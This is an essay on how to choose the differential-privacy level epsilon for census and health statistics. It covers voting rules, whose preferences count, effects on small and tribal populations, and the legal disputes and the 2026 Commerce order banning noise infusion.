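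A private vote needs some randomness, because otherwise the result can reveal someone's vote. If an attacker knows that four of the five people voted for 0.5, 1, 4 and 10, and the published median is 2, then the fifth person voted for 2. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) covers random voting systems in which people's rankings of the options determine the probability of each one. Gibbard proved that if no voter can gain by lying about their ranking, the system must be a lottery over simpler systems, each of which either depends on only one voter's ballot or restricts the outcome to a fixed pair of options.

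He gives examples of both kinds. In one, the organiser puts everyone's ballot in a hat, draws one and adopts its first choice. Voters gain nothing by lying, because a ballot either decides the outcome or has no effect. In another, the organiser draws two options from a hat and holds a majority vote between them. This counts everyone's opinion, but voters must rank all the options. In epsilon voting, people name only one value, and a ballot for 10 does not show whether the voter prefers 1 or 2.

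The remaining method is to draw a ballot from a hat, which the custodian can make private by adding phantom ballots that nobody cast. Suppose 1,000 people choose among five values and the custodian adds ten phantom ballots for each value. If the draw produces "10", that doesn't prove that anyone voted for it. One person's vote changes the chance of any result by a factor of at most 1.1, so the vote itself is differentially private at an ε of about 0.1. The chance of drawing a phantom ballot is under 5%.

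Drawing from the hat is fair in the sense that everyone has the same chance of deciding. But if 600 people want ε = 1 and 400 want ε = 10, the result will be ε = 10 almost 40% of the time, and an agency would struggle to defend that to the majority. Gibbard thought any such lottery "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions".

### Phantom votes and the median

Kohli and Laskowski find that a broader class of rules becomes possible if preferences are single-peaked. This class generalises the median and other order statistics, such as the second-lowest vote.

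The economist Hervé Moulin had described the rules of this kind that involve no chance in 1980. He considered rules in which each of n people reports only a favourite value. If such a rule is truthful and anonymous, and never picks a value when everyone would prefer some other one, it must be the median of the n real votes and n − 1 phantom votes that the organiser fixes in advance. With five voters there are four phantoms, and their position makes a large difference to the result:

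| Position of the four phantom votes | Chosen ε | What the rule amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| All at the lowest allowed value | 0.5 | The most cautious voter decides |
| Three at the lowest, one at the highest | 1 | The second most cautious voter decides |
| Two at the lowest, two at the highest | 2 | The ordinary median |
| All at 3 | 3 | ε is 3 unless everyone wants less or everyone wants more |
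| All at the highest allowed value | 10 | The least cautious voter decides |

All five rules are equally truthful, so an organiser has to choose between them on other grounds. One who believes nobody should have less protection than they want would use the top row. One who thinks weaker protection needs broad consent could require a large majority. The companies in the Iranian oil consortium adopted a similar rule in 1954. It set the country's yearly output at the highest level that companies with at least 70% of the shares had matched or exceeded in their votes. If the five people voting on ε had equal shares, this rule would give 1. Somebody has to place the phantoms before the vote, and their placement can make the same five ballots produce any ε from 0.5 to 10.

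### Keeping the votes secret

The simplest private vote is between two options. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* studies such an election, with voters who care about both the result and the secrecy of their votes. Suppose 520 of 1,000 people prefer ε = 1 to ε = 4. The custodian adds Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 to the count and adopts whichever option then has the majority. The wrong option wins about 7% of the time. If 600 people prefer ε = 1, a wrong result is almost impossible.

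The noise does not depend on the votes, so for any given amount of noise, a person's vote either makes no difference or tips the result towards the option she voted for. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) proves that honest voting remains best even for people who mind the small loss of privacy, as long as the noise is large enough. The noise that keeps votes secret can make an option win with fewer votes than the most popular one, but the shortfall depends on the noise and not on the number of voters, so it is a small share of a large electorate.

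Li, Liu and colleagues prove in *Differentially Private Condorcet Voting* that no differentially private voting rule can guarantee that an option wins when it beats every other head-to-head, or that an option loses when everyone prefers the same alternative to it. Under pure differential privacy, a result that is possible for one set of votes must be possible for every set, so the rule has to give ε = 4 some chance of winning, however tiny, even if all 1,000 people prefer ε = 1.

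That chance depends on where the rule adds its noise. Li and colleagues analyse several methods for votes with more than two options. For a vote on five values of ε, with a guarantee of ε = 1 for the vote itself, their formulas imply that the median is almost certain to be chosen if the rule adds Laplace noise to the margin in each head-to-head contest and the median wins all its contests by 100 votes or more. If the rule instead reverses the result of each contest with a fixed probability, the median is chosen only about 25% of the time, compared with 20% if the organiser drew lots, and a larger electorate does not help.

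In an example from Krehbiel, each person says whether she cares about privacy, and the custodian publishes a noisy count of those who do. The count also determines the ε that protects it, which is 1 if nobody cares, 0.2 if 24 people do and 0.1 if 99 do. One more answer hardly changes ε, whereas a single vote can move the median of five votes from 2 to 1. The example works only under her looser definition of differential privacy.

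Every private vote on ε needs its own ε, such as the 0.1 in the election above, which nobody has voted on. A second vote to choose that value would need yet another ε. The problem is minor in a large electorate, because the custodian can protect the ballots very strongly with little effect on the result. It is serious in a vote among 20 patients, where noise of 14 votes could easily overturn a clear majority.

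### Voting on how to divide the budget

Many of the hardest disputes over the 2020 census were about how to divide the privacy budget among tables. Voting on the division is harder than voting on the total, because the possible divisions do not lie along a line and so have no natural middle.

Majority voting can then cycle. Suppose there are three groups of equal size, and each cares only about a different table: age, race or housing. Giving half the budget to age and half to race beats equal thirds, because two groups gain. Giving 60% to age and 40% to housing beats that split, again because two groups gain. Giving half to race and half to housing beats that in turn, and so on without end.

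Taking the median for each table separately doesn't work either, because the medians may not add up to the total. The table below shows three voters dividing a total ε of 1, and three ways to combine their proposals.

| | Age | Race | Housing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Voter B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Voter C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Separate medians | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
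| Mean | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Moving phantoms | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

The separate medians would add up to more than the total budget. The means always add up to the total, but voters can manipulate them. If voter A falsely asks for the whole budget to go to age, the share for age rises from 0.47 to 0.53, closer to the 0.8 she wants.

The last row comes from research on how groups can divide money among projects. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) studies rules with phantom votes that move. With three voters, there are four phantoms for each table. They all start at zero and rise until the medians of the real and phantom votes add up to the total. In the version that *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) calls IndependentMarkets, the phantoms stay evenly spaced as they rise. In the example they stop at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The seven votes for age are then 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4,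 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, with a median of 0.4. If voter A asks for everything to go to age, the result stays the same.

The proof that these rules are truthful assumes that a voter measures her dissatisfaction by adding up the differences between her proposal and the result. This measure fits a privacy budget badly, though it may be reasonable for money. Reducing a table's ε from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the noise on a count from 2.0 people to 2.4, while reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the noise from 7 people to 14. Both losses count the same in the sum. If voters care about the noise, they may again gain by misreporting.

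A voter's views on the total and its division also affect each other. Someone might accept a total of 4 if most of it went to the tables she uses, but only 1 otherwise. If there were one vote on the total and then another on the division, she would have to guess the result of the second before she could answer the first.

Truthful rules are also limited in how fairly they can treat minorities. Suppose 2% of voters want the whole budget to go to figures on tribal areas and 98% want it all to go to something else. A proportional rule would give the tribal figures 2%. A moving-phantom rule can do this in such a simple case, but with more varied proposals the result may be far from proportional. Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas (2022), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees*, measure how far from proportional it can be. They find the best possible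 truthful rule for two projects and a nearly optimal moving-phantom rule for three. Other kinds of truthful rules exist for three or more projects, but de Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, prove that these face the same limits if they treat all voters alike and all projects alike, and respond smoothly to changes in the votes.

Even a proportional result might be wrong for a privacy budget. If people voted only for tables about their own group, small groups would receive the smallest shares, although noise damages their figures the most. Moving-phantom rules also differ in how well they satisfy voters overall, and *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (2026) ranks eight of them on this. Somebody would have to choose a rule before the vote.

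### Letting each person choose

A vote still imposes one ε on everybody. Under personalised differential privacy, each person i has her own εᵢ, and changing her data can alter the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(εᵢ).

One way to do this is to give some people's data less weight. *Fast Differentially Private Matrix Factorization* (2015) applies the idea to a system that learns from users' ratings. Everyone gets a basic level of protection that reduces accuracy very little. The ratings of users who ask for more protection count for less, which reduces what the output can reveal about them.

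The gain in accuracy over a single strict level can be large. Suppose half of the 1,000 people in the diabetes register insist on ε = 0.1 and the other half accept ε = 1. Using 0.1 for everyone adds noise to the count with a standard deviation of 14 people. Weighting each record in proportion to that person's ε and scaling up the result reduces this to 2.6 people. *Personalized Differential Privacy for Ridge Regression* (2024) reports consistent improvements for a common prediction method. In one set of tests, 34% of users required an ε of 0.01 and 23% accepted 1. The advantage shrank when the strictest users relaxed their demands, because everyone's levels were then more alike.

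But the weighted count is accurate only if the cautious half resembles the other half. People with diabetes may well be more cautious. If 20% of the cautious half and 5% of the others have it, the true count is 125, while the weighted estimate centres on 64. The register could avoid this bias by counting the two halves separately and adding the results. The noise in the cautious half's count would then be 14 people again, and the advantage over a single strict level would disappear.

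*Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand* (2025) addresses the connection between what people's data contain and how much privacy they want. In its example, people who are unusually heavy or light may ask for more privacy about their weight than others do.

The request can then reveal what it was meant to hide. Suppose 30% of people with diabetes ask for the strict level, but only 10% of people without it do. Anyone who learns that Jessie asked for the strict level can triple their odds that she has diabetes, which raises a belief of 1% to 2.9%. Publishing a count at ε = 1 would raise it to at most 2.7%. Krehbiel points out that decisions to opt out can leak information in the same way. A custodian therefore has to protect people's privacy settings as carefully as their data, and cannot let the output reveal too much about those settings.

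People who choose their own ε also have a reason to be more cautious than they would want everyone to be. If 999 people have chosen ε = 1, the last one can choose 0.1 with almost no effect on the published count's accuracy. Everyone is in the same position, so everyone may choose 0.1, and the noise rises from 1.4 people to 14 even if they would all have preferred ε = 1 for everyone. Possible remedies are paying people to accept a higher ε and holding a vote, since anyone who votes for 0.1 is choosing it for everyone and has to accept a less accurate count.

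## Whose privacy preferences should a decision-maker represent?

Before choosing ε by a vote or a welfare calculation, a decision-maker has to decide who votes or whose gains and losses count. That decision can change the result as much as any detail of the method.

### The candidates

Data subjects have the most obvious claim to representation because they bear the risk. But if only their privacy counted, the best ε would be 0 and the statistics would be useless. Data users who bear none of the risk would ask for the highest ε available. In a national census, nearly everyone belongs to both groups, which is a good reason to count the whole public. In a hospital's dataset, the groups hardly overlap. A few thousand patients bear the risk, while anyone who later falls ill may benefit. If the whole public decided, the patients would be a tiny minority in a decision about their own records.

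A custodian could instead give the most weight to the preferences of people with the most to lose, but nobody knows in advance who they will be. Abowd and Schmutte recall that during the Second World War the Census Bureau gave the Army small-area data for the internment of Japanese Americans, and gave the Secret Service individual records of those living in Washington, DC. The census was taken in 1940, before the United States entered the war, so a survey of privacy preferences that year would probably have missed the danger. Differential privacy would not have kept the individual records from the Secret Service, because it limits only what a custodian publishes.

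*Counted* (Hardy, 2026) reports that the White House budget office is considering a citizenship question for the 2030 census and a plan to reclassify noncitizens as nonresidents. Noncitizens could then have far more to fear from disclosure than they did in 2020.

Some people cannot state a preference. In Abowd and Schmutte's school-funding example, all 46 million people whose privacy is valued are children, so an adult has to set the value for them. Many adults also have someone else answer for them, since one person usually fills in the census form for a household. At consultations in 2019, tribal delegates told the Census Bureau that several families often share a home, although the form allows only one head of household.

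Later generations will use today's statistics, which may also reveal private information about them, such as a risk of inherited disease. Individual census records become public after 72 years, so a child counted at age five in 2020 will be 77 when hers is released. A custodian cannot ask these people what they would prefer, but it can appoint someone to argue for them or leave a margin of safety.

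### One set of preferences, three answers

Suppose everyone agrees on the list. The rule for combining preferences still matters, as the school-funding formula shows. Abowd and Schmutte put the cost of privacy loss at $1,400 per child for each unit of ε. That average could hide a wide spread. Imagine that the cost is $100 for 90% of the children and $13,100 for the other 10%, which also averages $1,400, and that all of them benefit equally from accurate funding. (The split is invented for illustration and does not come from their paper.) With equal weight on privacy and accuracy, a cost of k dollars gives

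ε = 2.52 × (k/1,400)^(−1/3).

| Rule | Cost it uses | ε | Typical error in a district's funding | Highest belief about a child, starting from 1% | ε with more weight on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Mean, $1,400 | 2.52 | $2,500 | 11% | 4.7 |
| Median | $100 | 6.1 | $1,000 | 81% | 11.4 |
| Priority to the most concerned | $13,100 | 1.2 | $5,300 | 3% | 2.3 |

The last column uses Abowd and Schmutte's alternative weight of 0.15 on privacy, which also takes account of people outside the schools. Even though everyone's preferences stay the same, ε moves from 1.2 to 11.4 depending on whom the decision-maker counts and how they combine those people's preferences.

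The argument for the utilitarian sum is that it counts both how many people lose and how much each loses. Moving from the ε it selects to the median's would, on the formula's own terms, leave each child in the majority about $1,100 better off and each child in the concerned tenth about $45,000 worse off. That trade is hard to defend, but the sum has a similar, milder problem. At ε = 2.52, the concerned tenth bear 94% of the total privacy cost, get no more from accurate funding than anyone else, and receive no compensation. The philosopher John Rawls objected to utilitarianism because it treats gains to some people as if they made up for losses to others.

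Exaggerating one's preferences does little to shift the median, and the median wins any majority vote, at least when preferences are single-peaked. But it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, and it barely depends on the size of the losing side. If the concerned group grew from 10% of children to 49%, the sum's ε would fall from 2.52 to 1.5, while the median's would stay at 6.1. At 51%, the median would drop to 1.2.

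Giving priority to the worst off makes most sense when the harm is grave. Slightly better school budgets elsewhere do not compensate a family that faces violence if a neighbour learns something about them. In the example, everyone else also loses fairly little, because lowering ε from 2.52 to 1.2 raises the typical funding error from about $0.70 per pupil to about $1.50. But the rule sets no limit on how much others can lose. If a single child among the 46 million had a cost of $10 million, ε would fall to 0.13 and the typical district's error would rise to about $48,000, even though that child would raise the mean cost by only 22 cents.

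It is also unclear who is worst off. A child in a poor district that loses funding because of noise added to the data may be worse off than a child whose data includes sensitive information.

Prioritarianism is a compromise that gives extra weight to the worse off without letting them decide alone. If every dollar lost by the concerned tenth counted three times, ε would be 1.8. This seems the most attractive of these rules, but someone has to choose the weight of three, and that choice is no easier to justify than choosing ε directly.

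### Who loses accuracy

The example assumes that everyone benefits equally from accuracy. In practice one ε affects people very differently, because noise of a given size is a larger share of a small count. *Reconstruction of age distributions from differentially private census data* includes figures on how often American counties have small populations of each group in the 2020 census:

| Group | Share of counties with 1,000 or fewer |
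|---|---|
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 98% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 87% |
| Asian | 78% |
| Black | 55% |
| Hispanic | 45% |
| White | 5% |

So a method that works well for large counts works well for white residents almost everywhere, but for other groups only in some places. *How differential privacy will affect our understanding of health* tested an early version of the Bureau's method on death rates and found that it changed the rates more for Black and Hispanic people than for white people, and more in less populous areas. *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor* cites two cases. In McCulloch County, Texas, the death rate for Black residents was 24% lower under the old method than under the new one. In Clarke County, Virginia, the rate for Hispanic residents was 21% higher under the old method. The rates for white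 residents in both counties changed by 0.3% or less. Slides from a 2022 presentation to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, include the complaint that "white and urban populations get to have accurate data" while non-white and rural ones do not.

The death rates are weak evidence about the final method because the Bureau greatly reduced the errors after its first trials. Critics also tended to compare the new figures with published 2010 figures, which swapping had already distorted. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, were the first outsiders to assess both methods. They found that the new method was about as accurate as swapping. The errors from either method were generally no larger than a census's other errors, though they could still be substantial in places with few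 people. Small populations therefore have a real grievance, but much of it applies to swapping too.

Errors can also favour small places. The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2025) notes that the 2020 method slightly inflated small populations, so rural areas typically gained people at the expense of other parts of their state. *Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes* (2024) finds a similar effect in survey planning. If noisy counts overstate a minority's size, the agency interviews more of its members and learns more about them. The effect grows as ε falls, so stronger privacy makes the results fairer in that setting. Noise therefore does not always hurt minorities, but an overcount does not help a town that needs to know how many children it has.

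Some of the unequal effects came from decisions about which groups' counts to keep accurate. In its *NAC Recommendations* (2021), the Census Bureau's National Advisory Committee examined the April 2021 trial, which aimed for accuracy for the largest racial or ethnic group in each area. In many small places, the smallest minorities lost most, and sometimes all, of their recorded population. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021) suggests that the same target could explain a bias it found against racially mixed areas. The committee also reported that counts of children were off by ten or more in 66% of unified school districts, and that more than 91,000 census blocks appeared to have children but no adults.

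### Tribal lands

Tribal nations had particular reason to worry. Other national surveys largely miss people on reservations, which makes the census "the only game in town", in the words of a National Academies workshop report. Tribes use it to decide where to put a grocery store or a daycare centre, and federal agencies use it to distribute money. The advisory committee estimated that a community of 400 could lose between $60,000 and $100,000 a year for ten years if noise lowered its count by 20 people.

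The National Congress of American Indians' *2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System* (2021) examined 617 tribal lands in the April trial. The Bureau's accuracy target covered only areas with at least 500 people, and 353 of these lands had fewer. At a total ε of about 4.5, 79 of them lost more than 5% of their population, compared with 41 at 12.2. Raising ε helped a good deal, but small lands still fell short of the accuracy standard for larger places.

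*New 2020 Census Rules Make It Harder to Navigate Native American Data* (Gregg, Trostle and Liebler, 2023) repeated the exercise with later demonstration data. The errors nearly cancelled when averaged over tribal areas of similar size, except that counts for the smallest areas, with 11 to 50 people, tended to be too low. But a tribal government cares about its own area, and the number of people who gave American Indian or Alaska Native as their only race was up to 20% too high in some areas and up to 38% too low in others.

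Gregg and colleagues found a second loss that has little to do with ε. In its detailed figures on individual tribes, the Bureau planned to publish fewer tables for smaller groups. In 2010, 394 people gave their tribe as Prairie Island Indian Community, and the Bureau published their total and a breakdown into 104 age groups for each sex. Under the planned thresholds, it would have published only the total. Over 80% of the tribal groups with data for a particular tribal area would also have lost their age tables. Groups of fewer than 100 people, however, would have appeared for the first time. Comparing values of ε alone would miss these changes because they affect which tables are published, not how much noise the tables contain.

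### Who is most exposed

Raising ε for figures about small groups would make those figures more accurate, but it would also weaken privacy protection for people who may face the greatest risk of re-identification. *A Roadmap for Greater Public Use of Privacy-Sensitive Government Data* (2022), a workshop report, concludes that this risk falls disproportionately on people with rare health conditions and on racial and ethnic minorities.

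An attack on census data reveals the most about people who differ from their neighbors. Suppose 49 of the 50 people on a block are white and one is Black. Anyone who guesses that each resident is white will be right 49 times without any attack. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* explains that this guess is always wrong for people outside the block's majority, so they are the ones an attack reveals something new about. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) examined the most vulnerable of them, who were also the only person of their sex and age group on their block. It found that the published 2010 tables revealed the race and ethnicity of more than 95% of this group.

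Critics dispute how much such attacks prove. The Bureau's researchers claimed that an attacker with good outside data could re-identify 179 million people. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) objects that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables, each assigning different identities, and that the Bureau relied on just one. Gregg and colleagues also cite work by Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper suggesting that chance may explain the Bureau's results.

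These objections apply more strongly to the national total than to the finding about isolated minorities. The 19-in-20 figure covers only blocks where just one reconstruction is possible, which answers Muralidhar's point for those blocks. Chance is also a poor explanation, because guessing from a block's majority would get every one of these people wrong. The number of Americans at serious risk is still debatable, but the evidence that the risk is unequal is fairly strong.

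At a conference in August 2026, a Census Bureau official called small groups "the hardest to protect" and said that disclosure avoidance also hurts them most, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026).

A custodian cannot give groups of different sizes both equal privacy protection and equally accurate figures. The advisory committee wanted the figures for every racial and ethnic group to be as accurate as those for non-Hispanic white people. If that means a standard deviation of 5% of each count, then with Laplace noise a group of 10,000 needs an ε of only 0.003, while a group of 40 needs 0.7, which is 250 times as much. The smallest groups, whose members an attacker can most easily single out, would therefore get the weakest protection. Using the same ε for every group would avoid this but give the smallest groups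 the least accurate figures relative to their size. A custodian who claims to treat everyone the same therefore has to specify whether that means equal accuracy or equal protection.

### Preferences that rest on ignorance or resignation

Some of the 90% who put the cost of privacy loss at $100 might do so because they assume their data have already leaked. The gift-card experiment gives reason to take this seriously. Suppose half of that 90% would say $2,000 if they thought protection was still possible. The ε based on the sum of costs would fall only from 2.52 to about 2.2, while the ε based on the median cost would fall from 6.1 to about 2.2. A custodian who relies on the median therefore has to worry much more about whether people have given up on privacy.

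There is a good argument for taking people's stated preferences as they are, because a custodian who may replace them with what people would say after more thought can arrive at almost any ε. But a company whose leaks have taught its customers to expect no privacy should not be able to cite their low expectations as consent.

A custodian can solve part of the problem by correcting people's beliefs while leaving their values alone. If someone thinks that a count released with ε = 0.1 will expose her, she is mistaken about a fact, and the custodian can tell her so. But there is no mistake to correct if she simply doesn't mind her neighbours knowing her age. Resignation is often partly a belief that protection is pointless, and sometimes that belief is true. If a fact about someone is already public, another publication that reveals it does her little further harm.

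The preferences that reached the Census Bureau during consultation on the 2020 census were much better informed about accuracy than about privacy. Data users could see the errors in each trial, but the advisory committee had to ask what raising ε from 12.3 to 15 would mean for privacy. (It multiplies the cap on an attacker's odds by about 15.) In the same document, the committee recommended a larger privacy budget. It also reported complaints that earlier consultations with tribes had not been meaningful, because the material was too complicated for people who did not know the system.

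### Confidentiality as a promise

Perhaps preferences should not settle the matter. On one view, the Bureau's legal duty of confidentiality is a promise to each respondent in return for a compulsory answer. Jessie could release the Bureau from its promise to her, but her neighbours could not do so for her, however many they are and however useful they would find the figures.

A right of this kind would work as a minimum level of protection that the custodian guarantees before it weighs anything. If the minimum is that publication must never make an attacker who starts out 50% sure more than 90% sure, ε can be at most 2.2. In the school-funding example, the utilitarian sum and the median would both give 2.2, and only the most concerned group's 1.2 would be unaffected. A strict enough minimum removes much of the argument about how to combine preferences, but it might also prevent many publications.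 Applied to the total budget, this minimum would have ruled out the 2020 redistricting file, which had an ε of 19.61.

The hardest problem for this view is that the promise includes no numerical limit on leakage, and it cannot mean no leakage at all. Someone has to decide how much risk is compatible with keeping the promise, and people's fears and needs are surely relevant to that decision.

Some claims to accurate data also rest on rights. The advisory committee warned that the privacy budget should not lead to a loss of constitutional rights, including the right to an equally weighted vote. A right to confidentiality may well override a business's wish for better market data, but it is less clear that it overrides a minority's claim to a fairly drawn district. When two rights conflict, the custodian still has to weigh one against the other.

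Still, the idea of a minimum, unlike any sum, gives respondents a limit they can point to, which the 2020 process lacked. It also requires whoever wants to go beyond that limit to justify doing so.

### Contextual integrity

*Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Benthall and Cummings, 2024) describes the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which privacy means that information flows in ways appropriate to its social setting. The theory rejects the assumption that privacy is a good of which people want more or less. A norm specifies who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and under what condition it may be shared. For example, a family doctor may send a patient's record to a specialist when the patient asks for a referral.

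A doctor who gossips about a patient breaks such a norm even if most people in town wouldn't mind. It would also be a violation if patients couldn't tell their doctors about their health. Whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the purpose of the setting, here people's health, balanced against the interests of those involved. Adding up everyone's preferences for secrecy would miss this, and so would leaving the matter to each individual, since followers of the theory doubt that personal control can solve privacy problems.

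Benthall and Cummings add a sixth element to the norm, the technical protection the information receives, such as "differential privacy with ε = 2". Without it, the theory cannot distinguish a census that uses swapping from one that uses differential privacy. Their norm for the redistricting data is that the Bureau may pass people's details to the public and to those who draw districts, as long as nobody can be re-identified. An infinite ε violates that condition because it guarantees no protection, while an ε of 0 makes the data useless for drawing districts.

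That leaves every value of ε in between. Benthall and Cummings say that social expectations about differential privacy have not settled, and they leave suitable values to future work. If people have no settled expectations, finding out what is appropriate will involve asking them, which again raises the disagreements about whom to ask and how to combine their answers. Old norms can also be unjust, so a custodian cannot simply follow custom.

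The theory is more helpful with questions that come before the choice of ε. Cummings and Sarathy imagine a health company that shares statistics about its users with insurers and is considering adding noise. If users object to insurers receiving the statistics at all, a smaller ε does not address their objection. *PIMENTO* (2026) turns norms written in ordinary language into database rules, and differential privacy then operates within those rules. Rules like these can determine which data a query may use, but someone must still choose ε, which limits how much the answer may reveal.

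### Indigenous data sovereignty

Benthall and Cummings's norm concerns information about individuals, but some groups also claim authority over information about the group as a whole. Cummings and Sarathy mention an extension called attribute privacy, which can hide a property of a whole dataset, such as a hospital's death rate. Ordinary differential privacy does not hide such properties.

Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about their own people and lands. "In a sense, this is their data," one interviewee says in the Associated Press's *Tribal nations face less accurate more limited 2020 census data* (2023). The National Congress of American Indians (2021), the oldest and largest organisation representing tribal nations, wrote to the Census Bureau that every tribal nation has "the right to be counted and to have accurate and usable data".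 It asked for formal consultation with tribes, separate from the comments the Bureau invites from all data users.

Giving tribal members more weight in a sum of preferences cannot satisfy a tribe's claim to speak for them as a government. The 394 people of Prairie Island are about one in 840,000 Americans, so their views make practically no difference under any rule that adds up or counts individual preferences. If their tribe is a government, its standing does not depend on its size, just as Wyoming's right to two senators does not.

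Tribal organisations mostly used the argument to ask for more accuracy. They wanted the Bureau to publish the exact population of every tribal area, and the Bureau declined. The advisory committee supported this request and added that if privacy required withholding counts below 10, the Bureau should decide in consultation with the tribe concerned. The National Congress also pointed out that the Bureau published exact totals for states, and said it was unclear why the Bureau would not do the same even for the combined tribal areas within a state.

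The comparison with states is strong in principle, but states have far larger populations than some tribal areas. An exact state total hides each resident among hundreds of thousands of others. In a village of 15, a neighbour who knows that the other 14 were counted can tell from an exact total whether the fifteenth was. This objection is much weaker for combined tribal areas with large populations.

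A tribe's government may also want something that some of its members do not. A member who fears her neighbours benefits from noise as much as anyone else, and a tribal council that asks for exact counts gives up some of her protection along with everyone else's. Many residents of tribal areas belong to other tribes or to none, and many tribal citizens live elsewhere. National governments face the same problem when they set ε, so it is no reason to deny tribes a say. It does suggest combining the tribe's authority with a minimum level of protection that no government can waive on an individual's behalf.

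The Bureau's final settings partly addressed the tribes' concerns by giving tribal areas a much larger share of the privacy-loss budget. James Tucker of the Native American Rights Fund told Schneider and Lee of the Associated Press that the Bureau had earlier considered dropping the detailed tribal tables. He thought it took the tribes' concerns to heart and made the data as accurate as it could while weighing them against privacy. This is a favourable account of consultation, but under data sovereignty the tribes would have done some of that weighing themselves.

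## Who has the authority to decide?

Career executives at the Census Bureau chose the privacy level for the 2020 census. In June 2026 their superior, the Secretary of Commerce, banned the method they had used. Companies that use differential privacy don't answer to the executives or the Secretary. The authority to decide comes from a different source in each case, and the people affected have different ways to object.

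### Title 13 and Alabama's lawsuit

The census operates under Title 13 of the US Code. Section 9 makes it a crime to publish anything from which someone could identify the data a particular person or business supplied. The law gives no numerical limit, so Congress has left the Census Bureau and the Department of Commerce to decide how much a publication can reveal before it breaks the law.

In March 2021 Alabama sued the Commerce Department to stop the Census Bureau from using differential privacy in the redistricting data. The state argued that the law entitled it to the real population counts for drawing districts, not deliberately altered ones. In June a panel of three federal judges refused to block the method. The judges thought it too early to say whether the figures would harm the state, because the Bureau had not yet published them. The Bureau published them in August, and Alabama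 dropped the suit in September. The case ended without a ruling on whether Title 13 permits or requires noise.

Courts are poorly placed to choose ε. A judge can decide whether an agency obeyed the law and explained itself, but only when someone who can show harm brings a case. A state can do this by comparing the published figures with its own records and pointing to a town whose published population is too low. Jessie would find it much harder to sue, because a neighbour who works out her diagnosis from a published table leaves no trace. Lawsuits are therefore more likely to push an agency towards accuracy than towards privacy.

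### The order of 4 June 2026

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), or DAO 216-26, is an internal order to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It makes accurate and objective information "a primary objective." The preferred method of disclosure avoidance for every product is coarsening, which means publishing less detail. Suppression, which means withholding figures, is a "last resort" for cases where coarsening is illegal or would make a product largely useless. The order bans noise infusion, stating that "any use of noise infusion is inconsistent with the Department's policies."

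The order leaves the confidentiality laws in force. It also requires that, before each product is published, the head of each agency review the law that applies to it with the department's lawyers.

A small table shows how the three kinds work. Suppose a village has 42 people with diabetes.

| Age | True count | Coarsening: rounded to the nearest 5 | Coarsening: wider age groups | Suppression | Noise at ε = 1 (one possible result) |
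|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 2 | 0 | 15 for everyone under 65 | Withheld | 3 |
| 40 to 64 | 13 | 15 | | Withheld | 12 |
| 65 and over | 27 | 25 | 27 | 27 | 28 |
| Total | 42 | 40 | 42 | 42 | 43 |

If the custodian withheld only the smallest count, anyone could recover it by subtracting 13 and 27 from 42. The custodian therefore has to withhold a second count, and readers then know exactly as much as they would from the wider age groups.

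Rounding to the nearest 5 gives a typical error of 1.4 people, the same as Laplace noise at ε = 1. Rounded counts are never off by more than two, while about 14% of the noisy counts would be. But rounding doesn't protect people reliably. If Jessie, who is 50, moves away, the count for her age group falls from 13 to 12 and the rounded figure falls from 15 to 10. A neighbour who knows that nothing else changed learns that she has diabetes. If the count had fallen from 14 to 13, the rounded figure would have stayed at 15 and the neighbour would have learned nothing. The wider age groups would also reveal her diabetes, since the figure for people under 65 drops from 15 to 14. With noise at ε = 1, the neighbour's odds that she has diabetes could grow at most 2.7-fold, whatever the count was.

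The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to entries in a dataset, and the Bureau had to decide what else that covers. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart 2026) reports that the Bureau counts swapping as noise, along with synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) when these are the final protection for a product. The Bureau still allows random rounding outside the 2030 census, but only with approval from DSEP, the committee that set the 2020 privacy level. Random rounding might change a count of 13 to 15 with 60% probability and to 10 with 40% probability. Over many counts, its typical error is 2 people, which is larger than the typical error from the noise at ε = 1 that the order forbids.

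*How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that officials distinguish the allowed method from the prohibited one by whether it leaves the underlying records intact. But adding Laplace noise to a finished count also leaves every record intact, so this test does not explain why only one is allowed.

### The reasons officials gave

The Bureau's leaders defended the order on 2 August 2026 at the Joint Statistical Meetings in Boston, the main annual conference of American statisticians. George Cook, the acting director, said the order was meant as a blunt statement that the Bureau will "disseminate more or less what it's collected". Officials said that noise changes the figures in ways that are hard to explain to users and that this threatens public trust. Users can at least see when a figure is missing or rounded and take account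 of it. Officials also said the White House Office of Management and Budget had raised concerns about noise several times.

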